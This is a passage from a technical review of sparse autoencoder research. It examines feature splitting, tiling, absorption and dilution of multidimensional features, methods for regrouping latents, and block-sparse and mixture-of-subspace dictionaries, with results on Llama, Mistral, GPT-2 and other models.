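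The 646.8 atoms can't be a separate set of tiles for each large feature. Even if only one feature in 16 had 16 dimensions, separate sets for those 16 features would total more than 10,000 atoms, and the dictionary had 4,096. Most of these atoms must therefore contribute to several features, and some contribute only slightly to features outside the subspace they mainly represent. In this experiment, a tighter budget diluted features across shared atoms instead of producing a tiling.

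The dictionary also had too few atoms for a tiling, which helps explain why this result differs from those of the toy experiments. The table compares the number of atoms in the dictionary with the number in a signed basis for all the features together. The figure for the 256 features again assumes that their dimensions are evenly spread.

| Data | Atoms in the dictionary | Atoms in a signed basis | Active latents | Result |
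|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle (Michaud and colleagues) | 4 to 24 | 4 | Not fixed | Tiling as atoms are added |
| One circle, sphere or helix (Dalili and Mahdavi) | 256 | 4 or 6 | 4, for TopK | Tiling |
| Sums of 4 from 48 shapes (Bhalla and colleagues) | 512 | 252 | 3 to 25 | Shattering, capture or dilution |
| Sums of 4 from 256 features (Dalili and Mahdavi) | 4,096 | About 4,350 | 64 | About two atoms per dimension |
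| The same features | 4,096 | About 4,350 | 32 | The same, except that 16-dimensional features are diluted |

A language model's dictionary could be in either situation. It may contain tens of thousands of latents, but nobody knows how many features they have to cover. If there are more features than latents, the dictionary cannot give every feature a signed basis. A common feature then gets spare atoms only where lowering its error reduces the loss more than representing a rare feature would.

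### Continuous concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for capture in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 entries. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text: the standard ℓ1 design, JumpReLU, TopK, and two variants of TopK called BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, usually with 64, 128 or 256 active, though for the ℓ1 design they set the penalty strength rather than the number of active latents. They analysed only the 16 of 25 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

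For concepts such as temperature, colour and years, they then reconstructed the activations from increasing numbers of latents. Averaged over concepts and autoencoders, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the subspace dimension, then levelled off. Partial reconstructions followed the curves in roughly straight pieces, and each new latent improved a limited region.

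These autoencoders therefore don't capture the concepts compactly, and Bhalla and colleagues classify them as diluted. Their strict standard for capture allows no more atoms than the subspace has dimensions. A signed basis uses twice that many, so it fails the standard even though it involves no tiling. Values "well beyond" the dimension are better evidence of dilution than a small excess, but an average over concepts doesn't show how far each one exceeds the dimension.

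Individual latents show a mixture of patterns. On the weekday circle, each day's region has its own strongest latent, which resembles tiling. The steering experiments and natural text suggest that the model represents seven states rather than a continuous ring. If so, one latent per day is the right description. The weekday result therefore doesn't show that autoencoders break up continuous features.

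The latents for years are harder to interpret as tiles. Most of the autoencoders have some latents that respond to a year's last digit and others that carry information about the decade. A latent that fires for 1974, 1984 and 1994 doesn't cover one region of a timeline, and could instead represent the digit as a separate feature. Ten digit latents and 20 decade latents can together identify 200 years, while a tiling with one latent per year would need 200 latents.

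Months in Mistral-7B show a similar spread across latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents for their response to months, and the 12 dominant latents for month names contributed only 28% of the total activation of those 77. If each month had one latent, we would expect 12 latents to contribute nearly all of it. The other 65 might respond to other aspects of dates or to the surrounding text, so the 77 may not all be tiles of one circle.

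The choice of latents also varies between autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues found that atoms matched only weakly across the Llama dictionaries, as did the latents' responses to random text. But on points from a single concept, the autoencoders' responses matched closely. This suggests that the autoencoders preserve similar information about the concept but divide it among latents differently.

### Ten latents in a dictionary of ten million

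The clearest case of tiling in a language model is also evidence against unlimited tiling. Gurnee and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers together, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its dictionary had 10 million latents, but only ten of them represented the number of characters in a line.

The latents' ranges widen as the count increases, and their sums follow the curve with slight kinks near the atoms. The evidence for a tiling is that each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. The number of latents alone wouldn't be enough, because a signed basis for the six-dimensional subspace would use 12.

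Similar families of character-count latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes. If common features absorbed most of a dictionary's spare latents, we might expect hundreds of latents with narrow ranges, since character count should be common in line-wrapped text, where every token has one. Some latents did split as the dictionary grew, but they split by line width, which is a different property of the text.

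Noise may explain why the latents' ranges stay wide. The classifiers described earlier were typically off by five characters, which suggests that a latent meant for a single count would often miss it or fire on neighbouring counts. Ten latents covering 150 characters are about 15 characters apart, three times the typical error. The synthetic circles and spheres of Michaud and colleagues had no comparable noise, so their autoencoders could keep benefiting from much narrower tiles.

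Line position might also be an unusually clean example. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. They found one-dimensional curves tiled by latents when the model could work out the value locally from a token's identity. When it had to combine information across positions or extract meaning from the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The results also depended on the model, with the indentation curve twisting much more in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models.

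## Does feature splitting hide subspaces, and can they be recovered?

Some feature splitting hides subspaces, and researchers have recovered a few of them by regrouping latents after training. But latents also split for other reasons that leave similar patterns in the dictionary, so a family of related latents is weak evidence for a subspace.

### The first examples of splitting

When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary, the single base64 latent was replaced by several with similar directions. One of them fires mostly on digits, which they traced to the tokenizer. It would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token implies that the next token is not a digit. Letters and digits are discrete categories, so a continuous subspace is an unlikely explanation for this part of the split.

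Latents for mathematical text also split. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of generic continuations such as "denominator". Finer latents raised the probability of "dataset" in texts on machine learning and "quotient" in abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues linked latents that fired on similar tokens across dictionaries and found that, as the dictionary grew, latents both split and merged to form finer ones, rather than forming the tree that splitting alone would produce.

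### Categories and combinations

In a hierarchy, a latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra, geometry and other fields. Each new atom would combine a shared direction for mathematics with a direction specific to its field. This fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that the finer features are real and that a small dictionary merges them.

A latent can also represent a combination of features that the network stores separately. Suppose a network has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square using two of them, while a dictionary with nine, one for each colour-shape pair, can use a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why a sparsity penalty favours combinations even when colour and shape are independent.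 If the six directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the ℓ1 penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to 1.41 with the larger dictionary, although its nine latents add no information to the original six.

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It described each atom as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. For example, it split the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so this is good evidence that many atoms contain combinations, but not that they contain nothing else.

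### Absorption

A general latent can also stop firing wherever a more specific one fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this absorption. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the paper found a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" supplies the missing information. Its atom has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's, but its coefficient is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

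Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's score for the correct first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

Sparsity again explains this. "Short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. In a synthetic test with four perpendicular features, one feature was on in 25% of samples and another in 5%. When the two were independent, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When the rarer feature occurred only alongside the more common one, its atom became the sum of both directions, and the general latent stopped firing on those samples. For these two features, absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25 and the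 ℓ1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27, without any loss of accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where the general latents don't fire at all and a single other latent dominates, so it probably underestimates absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the missing part.

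### A split with no apparent meaning

Some splits fit none of these explanations. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examines autoencoders trained on sentences with two names, where a language model has to predict the right name. The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders often represented it with ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no clear shared meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. Latents from different training runs and datasets resembled each other more than chance would predict, and the same behaviour appeared in a toy model, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting. Finding many latents for a feature therefore doesn't show that it has many values, let alone that it is continuous.

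### Wider dictionaries both add and refine

Leask and colleagues also measured how much of a wider dictionary is new. They added each latent from a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction. The others usually made it worse because they duplicated information already there, but they could replace the latents they resembled.

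By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%, were novel. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its most similar atoms in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Between autoencoders of the same size, only 6% of latents were novel, so most of the 43% comes from the difference in width rather than chance differences between training runs. Adding all the novel latents lowered the squared error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two autoencoders. Replacing groups of old latents with their finer counterparts almost always reduced the number of active latents.

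A novel latent need not represent a new feature. Suppose the smaller dictionary has one atom on a circle, and the larger dictionary has a ring of eight, including that atom. Three of the eight lie within 45° of the old atom and count as refinements. The other five count as novel, even though all eight belong to the same feature.

Some refined latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which Leask and colleagues read as a sign of interpolation or composition. The directions alone can't distinguish the two cases. An atom for blue squares has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the atoms for blue and for square, and an atom halfway between two perpendicular atoms of a circle has the same similarity with each of those. We have to look at the data to tell them apart, because the two components on a circle occur in every proportion, whereas the blue and square components always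 occur in the same one.

### Which observations separate the explanations?

The table shows an idealised example of each explanation. In these examples, separate components are perpendicular and equally strong, each text has one field of mathematics, and each picture has one object.

| Explanation | Example | Highest similarity between atoms | Dimensions spanned | Latents that fire together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
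| Tiled continuous feature | Ring of eight | 0.71 | 2 | Neighbours |
| Hierarchy | Eight fields of mathematics | 0.5 | 8 | None |
| Combinations | Nine coloured shapes | 0.5 | 5 | None |
| Absorption | "Starts with S" and "short" | 0.71 | 2 | None |

All four produce atoms with similar directions, so decoder similarity can identify related latents but not why they are related. Co-activation is only slightly more informative. Overlapping tiles fire with their neighbours, but if a tiling uses one atom at a time, its latents are mutually exclusive, like those for categories and combinations.

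The number of dimensions the atoms span helps to rule out a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, each field of mathematics adds its own direction, while the atoms of a ring stay in one plane however many there are. But many atoms can also span few dimensions when they represent combinations, as when ten colours and ten shapes give 100 latents in 19 dimensions.

We must also distinguish a small group of directions from a small group of latents. Two directions reproduce the whole ring, but no two of its latents do so with the coefficients the encoder gives them. Bhalla and colleagues saw this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, using three latents for days and three for colours. In each case, projecting the original activations onto the span of the three atoms showed the shape more faithfully than reconstructing it from the latents' coefficients.

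A more direct test uses intermediate values: as a continuous variable changes, one tile's response should fall while its neighbour's rises. A latent for blue squares has no such neighbour, because squares don't gradually become circles in the data. The test requires knowing the variable and having examples labelled with its values. Smooth responses can also come from noise around discrete values, as the weekdays show, so the test works best together with evidence that later layers use the intermediate values.

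*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related test to find groups of latents whose joint values represent a mixture of several possibilities. Latents that merely cover different regions of a subspace can look like such a mixture, so the paper checks whether the group's joint coordinates predict more than its best single latent does. Steering the model gave suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the mixtures.

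Combinations allow another test, because their parts can occur separately. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) presents two known features separately and then together, and compares the active latents. If each feature has its own latents, the joint input should activate every latent that was active for either feature alone. A latent for blue squares breaks this rule if it replaces the latents for blue and square. In synthetic data, sufficiently wide autoencoders followed the rule, so width alone doesn't force combination latents to appear. The test doesn't apply to hierarchies or circles, because an input can't contain "short" without starting with S, and a circular feature takes only one value at a time.

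Growing the dictionary also doesn't distinguish tiling from combinations, because both add atoms faster than dimensions. A hierarchy instead adds a dimension with each new category, and absorption adds exceptions to the general latent.

Chanin and colleagues use a different test, which detects splits without explaining them. They train a classifier for a property, such as the first letter of a word, on one latent, then on two, and so on. They count a split when adding a latent raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent sharply raised the score for the letter L, because one latent fires on lowercase l and the other on uppercase L. A ring of eight latents that each cover an eighth of a circle would also count as a split, since every added latent raises the score by at least 0.067.

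### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues tried to recover subspaces by clustering atoms that point in similar directions. In the simpler version of their method, they linked every pair of atoms whose cosine similarity was above a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and looked for shapes such as circles.

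The method relies on sparsity penalties favouring a tiling, in which each atom is similar to its neighbours. Atoms on opposite sides of a ring then end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. In a synthetic test with 64 latents and circles in two perpendicular planes, clustering the atoms by angle recovered both planes exactly.

The chain breaks when the tiling is coarse. A threshold of 0.7 keeps a ring of eight atoms together but breaks up a ring of seven. If an autoencoder uses a signed basis for the plane, its four atoms are perpendicular or opposite, and no positive threshold links them. Clustering by direction therefore fails when the dictionary represents the subspace most compactly. Lowering the threshold can join too many atoms. Just below 0.5, all nine coloured shapes form one cluster, because the blue square links to the blue circle and the blue circle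 links to the red circle.

Low similarity between individual atoms also doesn't guarantee that clusters occupy separate subspaces. If an atom has a similarity of 0.3 with each of six mutually perpendicular atoms in another cluster, its overlap with their span is 0.73.

Engels and colleagues used this approach to find the circles described earlier for days, months and years in GPT-2, but they don't know why they found so few interpretable multidimensional features. They suggest that the clustering may be too weak, that most such features may need more than two dimensions, that they may have failed to interpret some clusters, or that few such features exist.

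*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also built subspaces from clusters of latents, as a baseline for its own method. These subspaces did significantly better than the other baselines, but the clusters varied widely in size, usually with a few large ones and many that had only a few latents.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their firing patterns instead. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts influence one another. The method first reduces each code to a list of on and off states, with sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. It then fits a probability distribution to these states:

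p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The first sum runs over latents, and each h adjusts how often a latent fires. The second runs over pairs, and Jᵢⱼ, called a coupling, measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other when the states of all the others are fixed. For only two latents, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln[P(both on) P(both off) / (P(only i on) P(only j on))]

If two latents are each on in 10% of samples and are independent, both are on in 1% of samples and J is zero. J rises to 0.71 if both are on in 5% of samples and falls to −0.63 if both are on in 0.1%.

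A positive coupling suggests shared use, as in capture, and a negative one indicates mutual exclusion, as in shattering. Diluted features produce both.

An ordinary correlation also includes indirect links. Latents for Monday and January might fire in the same texts because both words appear in dates. If a third latent fires on dates, the model can fit the correlation through that latent and leave the coupling between Monday and January near zero. If no latent represents the shared context, the correlation remains in their coupling.

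Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of on and off states. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by fitting the model to predict each latent's state from the others, with a penalty against unnecessary couplings. They then run a standard algorithm for finding communities, which are groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. The algorithm uses the size of each coupling but not its sign, so it can find both groups that fire together and groups that exclude one another. Finally, they check whether a few directions account for most of the variation in each group's codes.

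To classify a group, they average the signs of its couplings, counting each as +1 or −1. The classification depends on the threshold they choose. In a ring of eight where only neighbours fire together, 8 of the 28 pairs might have positive couplings and the other 20 negative. The average is then −0.43, which counts as shattering with a threshold of 0.4 and as dilution with a threshold of 0.5.

Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect for rare latents. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 64 active per token, an average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens. Two independent latents that each fire this often would fire together about four times in a million tokens, and about 2% of such pairs would by chance never fire together in a sample of that size. The dictionary has 537 million pairs, so this could produce millions of false exclusions. The method therefore needs large samples and a strong penalty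 on weak couplings.

### What regrouping found in Llama

On their synthetic mixture of 48 shapes, Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups that matched the true shapes and reproduced their geometry. They then applied the method to one of their BatchTopK autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew from labelled data. They also found a group they hadn't looked for, which represents measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The method can therefore suggest new candidates, but these results don't show how many groups it misses or how many are spurious.

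They compared five grouping measures on only nine latents, the three most relevant to each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). The measures were decoder similarity, correlation between activation strengths, pointwise mutual information, Ising couplings, and conditional co-activation, which is the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

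With nine latents, only nine of the 36 pairs belong to the same concept, and the three concepts are easy to tell apart. The comparison supports using firing patterns rather than directions, but gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler. A fairer test would include related concepts that often occur together, such as days and months, where removing indirect links should matter most.

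Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several properties obscure the firing patterns. In Llama they mostly found dilution, and diluted features don't form clear communities in their analysis, so the method is weakest on the case it most often needs to handle there. Goodfire also doubts that regrouping latents is the most efficient approach and is developing new architectures to find such structures directly.

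Even together, firing patterns and directions may not clearly link two blocks that share a feature. When two blocks shared one in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, they were nearly perpendicular and fired together only somewhat more often than chance.

### How much splitting comes from subspaces?

None of these studies measures that share. The theorems of Dalili and Mahdavi show that a subspace can cause splitting, but not how often it does. Dalili and Mahdavi also measured about two atoms per dimension in groups of similar atoms, but combinations can produce a similar ratio without any continuous feature. For example, nine latents for coloured shapes span five dimensions, which gives 1.8 atoms per dimension.

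Leask and colleagues classify 57% of latents as refinements, but that group includes combinations, categories and near-copies of latents in the smaller dictionary, and it leaves out tiles that point away from the existing atoms. So the 57% isn't an estimate of the share either.

Subspaces clearly explain some families of latents, such as the ones for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But there is also direct evidence for combinations and absorption, and absorption appears in every autoencoder tested for it. It would therefore be wrong to assume that splitting usually indicates a hidden subspace.

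Researchers could estimate how often feature splitting hides a subspace by drawing a random sample of latents from a small dictionary, finding the latents that replace them in a wider one, and testing each group of replacements for intermediate values that the network uses. Existing searches start from familiar concepts or select the clusters that look most multidimensional, so the proportion of subspaces they find is weak evidence about splitting in general.

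## Do dictionaries made of blocks recover what atoms split?

Block dictionaries recover much of what atoms split, but not reliably. In synthetic data built from known subspaces, they recover the features far more completely than single atoms do. In trained networks, they keep more of a concept together but reconstruct activations slightly less well. Some features still split across blocks, and unrelated features can share a block, so a block in a dictionary doesn't prove that the network has a multidimensional feature.

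### How a block autoencoder works

A block autoencoder differs from a standard one mainly in how it chooses which coefficients to keep. The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix to get k positive or negative coefficients, z₁, …, z_k, for each block. It then computes each block's length, √(z₁² + … + z_k²), keeps the s longest blocks and sets the coefficients of all the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining coefficient by its atom and adds up the results.

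Suppose one block has coordinates (0.6, −0.8) and another has (0.9, 0). Their lengths are 1 and 0.9, so if only one block can be active, the encoder keeps the first. A TopK autoencoder with one active latent would keep the coefficient 0.9 instead.

Fel and colleagues select blocks this way in two of their three designs. In the third, the group lasso design, each block has a learned threshold θ, and the encoder multiplies the block's coordinates by

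max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0)

This shortens every block by θ and sets any block shorter than θ to zero. All the coordinates in a block shrink by the same factor, so the block keeps its direction. With θ = 0.3, a point at 30° on the unit circle stays at 30°. If we subtracted 0.3 from each coordinate separately, as an ℓ1 penalty does, the point would move to about 19°.

None of these designs applies a ReLU to the coordinates. With a ReLU, a block could combine its atoms only with non-negative weights, so its outputs would form a cone. If the k atoms are perpendicular, the cone contains 1/2^k of the directions in the subspace, which is a quarter of a plane but only 1/64 of a six-dimensional subspace. A circle would need four blocks, one for each quadrant, so the dictionary would still tile the circle, only in larger pieces.

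Signed coordinates let the block reach the whole plane with two atoms. Adding a third atom instead, as in the earlier example, would also work. Fel, Kowal and Byun note in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered in all three designs.

### A test with known features

To test whether blocks recover features, Fel and colleagues generated data from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, which span two or three dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four features, with no added noise. All features had the same average squared length.

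After training, each feature was matched to the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. The feature's score was the fraction of its variance that this block reproduced on its own. The three block designs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, and a TopK autoencoder averaged about 0.53. A reference method that was given the true subspaces and told which of them were active reached 0.99.

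To make the comparison fair, each method used its best settings from a sweep over dictionary size and number of active units. The TopK autoencoder was also scored on a group of atoms, using the best-fitting two for a circle and the best three for a sphere. Its coefficients could take either sign, so two atoms would have been enough for a circle if training had produced a suitable pair.

The score of 0.53 therefore means that no small group of atoms represented a typical curved feature. The autoencoder may still have kept the information, because a ring of eight atoms that reproduced a circle exactly would also score badly when reduced to two. Single atoms should have no disadvantage on the line segments. If those were recovered almost perfectly, the curved features must have averaged less than 0.1.

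Interference between features may explain much of the remaining gap between the blocks and the reference method. Three other active features, pointing in random directions, add about 3k/128 of a feature's average squared length to its block, or 7% for k = 3. The reference method avoids this interference by solving for all four active features together, whereas a block encoder computes each block separately.

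The data exactly match the block model's assumptions, so this test shows that block autoencoders can recover subspaces when the data contain them. It can't show whether activations in real networks have this structure.

### Features that still split

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a follow-up study, reports a lower score on similar data. The design with perpendicular atoms, using 256 blocks of three with four blocks active, reproduced 0.77 of a feature's variance on average. A standard autoencoder with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. Grouping its atoms after training, based on when they fired, raised this to 0.60 or 0.65, depending on the method, which closed up to about 70% of the gap.

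When some features tended to occur together, the blocks still scored 0.77, but the regrouped atoms fell to 0.41 and 0.59. This is the clearest advantage of learning blocks during training. Methods that group latents by when they fire can mistake features that often occur together for parts of one feature.

In each of ten training runs, some features needed two blocks and others weren't well recovered even with eight. But for every feature, a single block was enough in at least one run, so none of the shapes was impossible to recover. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even to exactly one per feature. When eight blocks could be active instead of four, every feature split across blocks.

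Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem on single-block recovery doesn't rule this out, because it covers data with only one feature, and these dictionaries had to learn sums of four features.

The same study followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up sharing a feature. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the feature around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first became more alike, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, possibly because each block learns mainly from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other. After they separate, each block covers variation that the other misses, so removing either would raise the error. The study doesn't fully explain the split, because two perpendicular parts reconstruct a feature best when they fire together, and a limit of four active blocks discourages this.

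A modified selection rule called Tournament Top-K reduced the splitting. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already selected. Two competing blocks must then each reconstruct the whole feature alone on some samples, which makes their subspaces more alike. Once the overlap passes a second threshold, the block that has won more often replaces the other in all later contests. On data with correlated features, this rule raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90.

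Giving blocks different sizes worked less well. A dictionary with blocks of one, two and three atoms could have reached a lower loss than one with equal blocks, but training never reached it. With ordinary selection, the larger blocks tended to have greater lengths and ended up representing the line segments. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size caused the one-atom blocks to be selected too often. Features also stayed in the blocks that first learned them, because moving one would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

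### Why a mixture of subspaces can't represent a sum

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use subspaces in a different way. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre μ and a low-dimensional subspace of variation around it. The model assumes that one region produces each activation:

x = μ + Wz + noise

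The columns of W span the region's subspace, and z gives the position within it. After training, MFA calculates the probability that each region produced a given activation, then averages the regions' reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities.

This works badly when several features are active at once. If two features contribute points from different planes, the sum of those points usually lies in neither plane. The method estimates each region's coordinates as if that region alone had produced the activation, and the regions' weights must add up to 1. The weights therefore represent uncertainty about which region is responsible, and can't indicate that several are present.

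Suppose four perpendicular features of equal length are active, each with its own region centred at the origin. Each region reconstructs its own feature correctly, but averaging them with equal weights gives a quarter of the true sum. This explains 44% of the squared length, and any other weights explain less. In the synthetic test of Fel and colleagues, where four features were also active at once, MFA's overall reconstruction levelled off at about 47%, and the average score for recovering each feature was 0.38.

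They repaired this without discarding the learned subspaces. For each activation, they selected the best-fitting subspaces and solved for the coordinates in all of them together, in some cases after a little further training with block selection. The score rose to about 0.88, so MFA had already learned useful subspaces and failed mainly when combining them. They describe the repair as a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption that one region produces each activation.

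They also modified SMixAE, a block method Francel introduced in 2026. The original passes the activation through a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, before projecting it onto each block. It also selects blocks across a whole batch of samples. Removing the rectifier and selecting blocks separately for each sample raised the score from about 0.71 to 0.85. Because they report the two changes together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the rectifier.

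### Mixtures in language models

Despite this weakness, MFA performs well on language models. Shafran and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions of ten dimensions each. They tested whether a small selection of its directions could isolate a variable, such as a city's continent, so that changing the variable changed the model's answer. MFA scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than sparse autoencoders in all eight tests.

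But most of this advantage may not come from the subspaces. Using only the centres of the regions in Gemma barely changed the scores for continent, language and country. Only the task of tracking an option's position in a multiple-choice question needed the subspaces, with accuracy falling from 80% to 39% without them. MFA also usually steered text better than sparse autoencoders, but that experiment moved activations towards the centres and didn't use the subspaces.

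MFA also divides broad concepts among several regions. For example, neighbouring regions cover happiness, surprise and other specific emotions. A language model judged that 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A method built from subspaces can therefore still split a concept, though into larger pieces than single atoms.

### Blocks and single atoms in GPT-2

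Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks with single atoms more directly, using the four GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier. All four had the same number of atoms and about the same number of active coefficients.

They measured absorption, in which other latents take over from a concept's main ones, for first letters and for ten families of words, including weekdays, countries and animals. They also tested whether the units that best detect a family reveal which member is present, by giving a classifier the coordinates of either one block of six atoms or up to six single latents.

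| Measure | Blocks | Best single-atom result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Mean first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Next-token prediction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The blocks seem to reconstruct only slightly worse, but their shortfall from a perfect next-token score is about four times as large. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can use a written description of a unit to predict when it fires. The three single-atom designs scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block may be harder to describe because it combines several related values.

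The family absorption test favours blocks because it treats a whole block as one unit but counts each latent separately. If different weekdays use different atoms in the same block, the test shows no absorption. Blocks are meant to keep related values together, but the score would be just as good if the block's six atoms represented separate features.

The member prediction test also puts a tiling at a disadvantage, because a latent is eligible only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. In a dictionary with one latent for each weekday, each would fire on about a seventh of the examples, so none would qualify, even though together they would identify the day perfectly. So the result shows that block units that detect a family also tend to distinguish its members, but it does not show that the rest of the standard dictionary lacks this information. When the limit rose from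 six atoms to 24, the blocks' lead shrank from 17 percentage points to 8.

The first-letter test is fairer because it scores individual coordinates in both kinds of dictionary, but its results are less consistent. Across three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, the blocks had the lowest mean absorption in four of the nine comparisons and the lowest family absorption in all nine, though in one case by only half a percentage point.

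### How much depends on block width?

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the number of atoms per block while keeping the total numbers of atoms and active coefficients fixed. The table gives their results for 12,288 atoms with 120 active coefficients.

| Atoms per block | Active blocks | Next-token score | Mean family absorption | Mean first-letter absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 51.4% | 12.3% |
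| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 5.1% | 13.2% |

Family absorption falls sharply as blocks get wider, while first-letter absorption shows no clear trend. Blocks of two had about as much family absorption as the best standard autoencoder of the same size, which scored 49.7%. If the weekdays occupy only a plane, two coordinates should be enough for them, yet family absorption kept falling up to blocks of eight. The families may span more dimensions than the two their best-known circles occupy, or wider blocks may hide more absorption because the test counts each block as a single unit.

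Wider blocks aren't always better, however. With 240 active coefficients, family absorption was 36.6% for blocks of six and 50.5% for blocks of eight.

### Removing and adding blocks in Mistral-7B

To test whether a model uses what a block contains, Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on Mistral-7B with a dictionary of 4,096 blocks of eight atoms each. For months and for weekdays, they selected the block whose length best distinguished those names from other words. Their prompts repeat a sentence and stop before the name, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on".

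The first intervention removed the part of the activation in the block's subspace at the position of the original name. The total probability of month names as the next word fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, and that of weekday names fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other blocks or random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and neither did subtracting a random vector with the same length as the removed part.

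They also tried to add the concept by replacing the original name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and adding the block's average contribution for month or weekday names at twice its normal strength. The probability of a month name rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1%. Adding vectors of the same length from other blocks or in random directions raised neither probability above 12%.

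These interventions are good evidence that the blocks contain information the model uses to predict months and weekdays. Removing the blocks still left the correct type of name with a probability above 40%, so they don't contain all of that information. The experiment measured only the total probability of all months or weekdays, so it doesn't show whether the model uses positions inside a block to predict a particular one. The added vector was the same for every prompt, and a single atom pointing in that direction could have had the same effect.

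### One block for curves in InceptionV1

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a better test of position inside a block. Earlier researchers found neurons that each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, with gaps between some of the ranges. Sparse autoencoder latents filled most of the gaps but also responded to narrow ranges. Fel and colleagues found that one block of 16 atoms stayed active at every orientation and encoded the angle in its coordinates.

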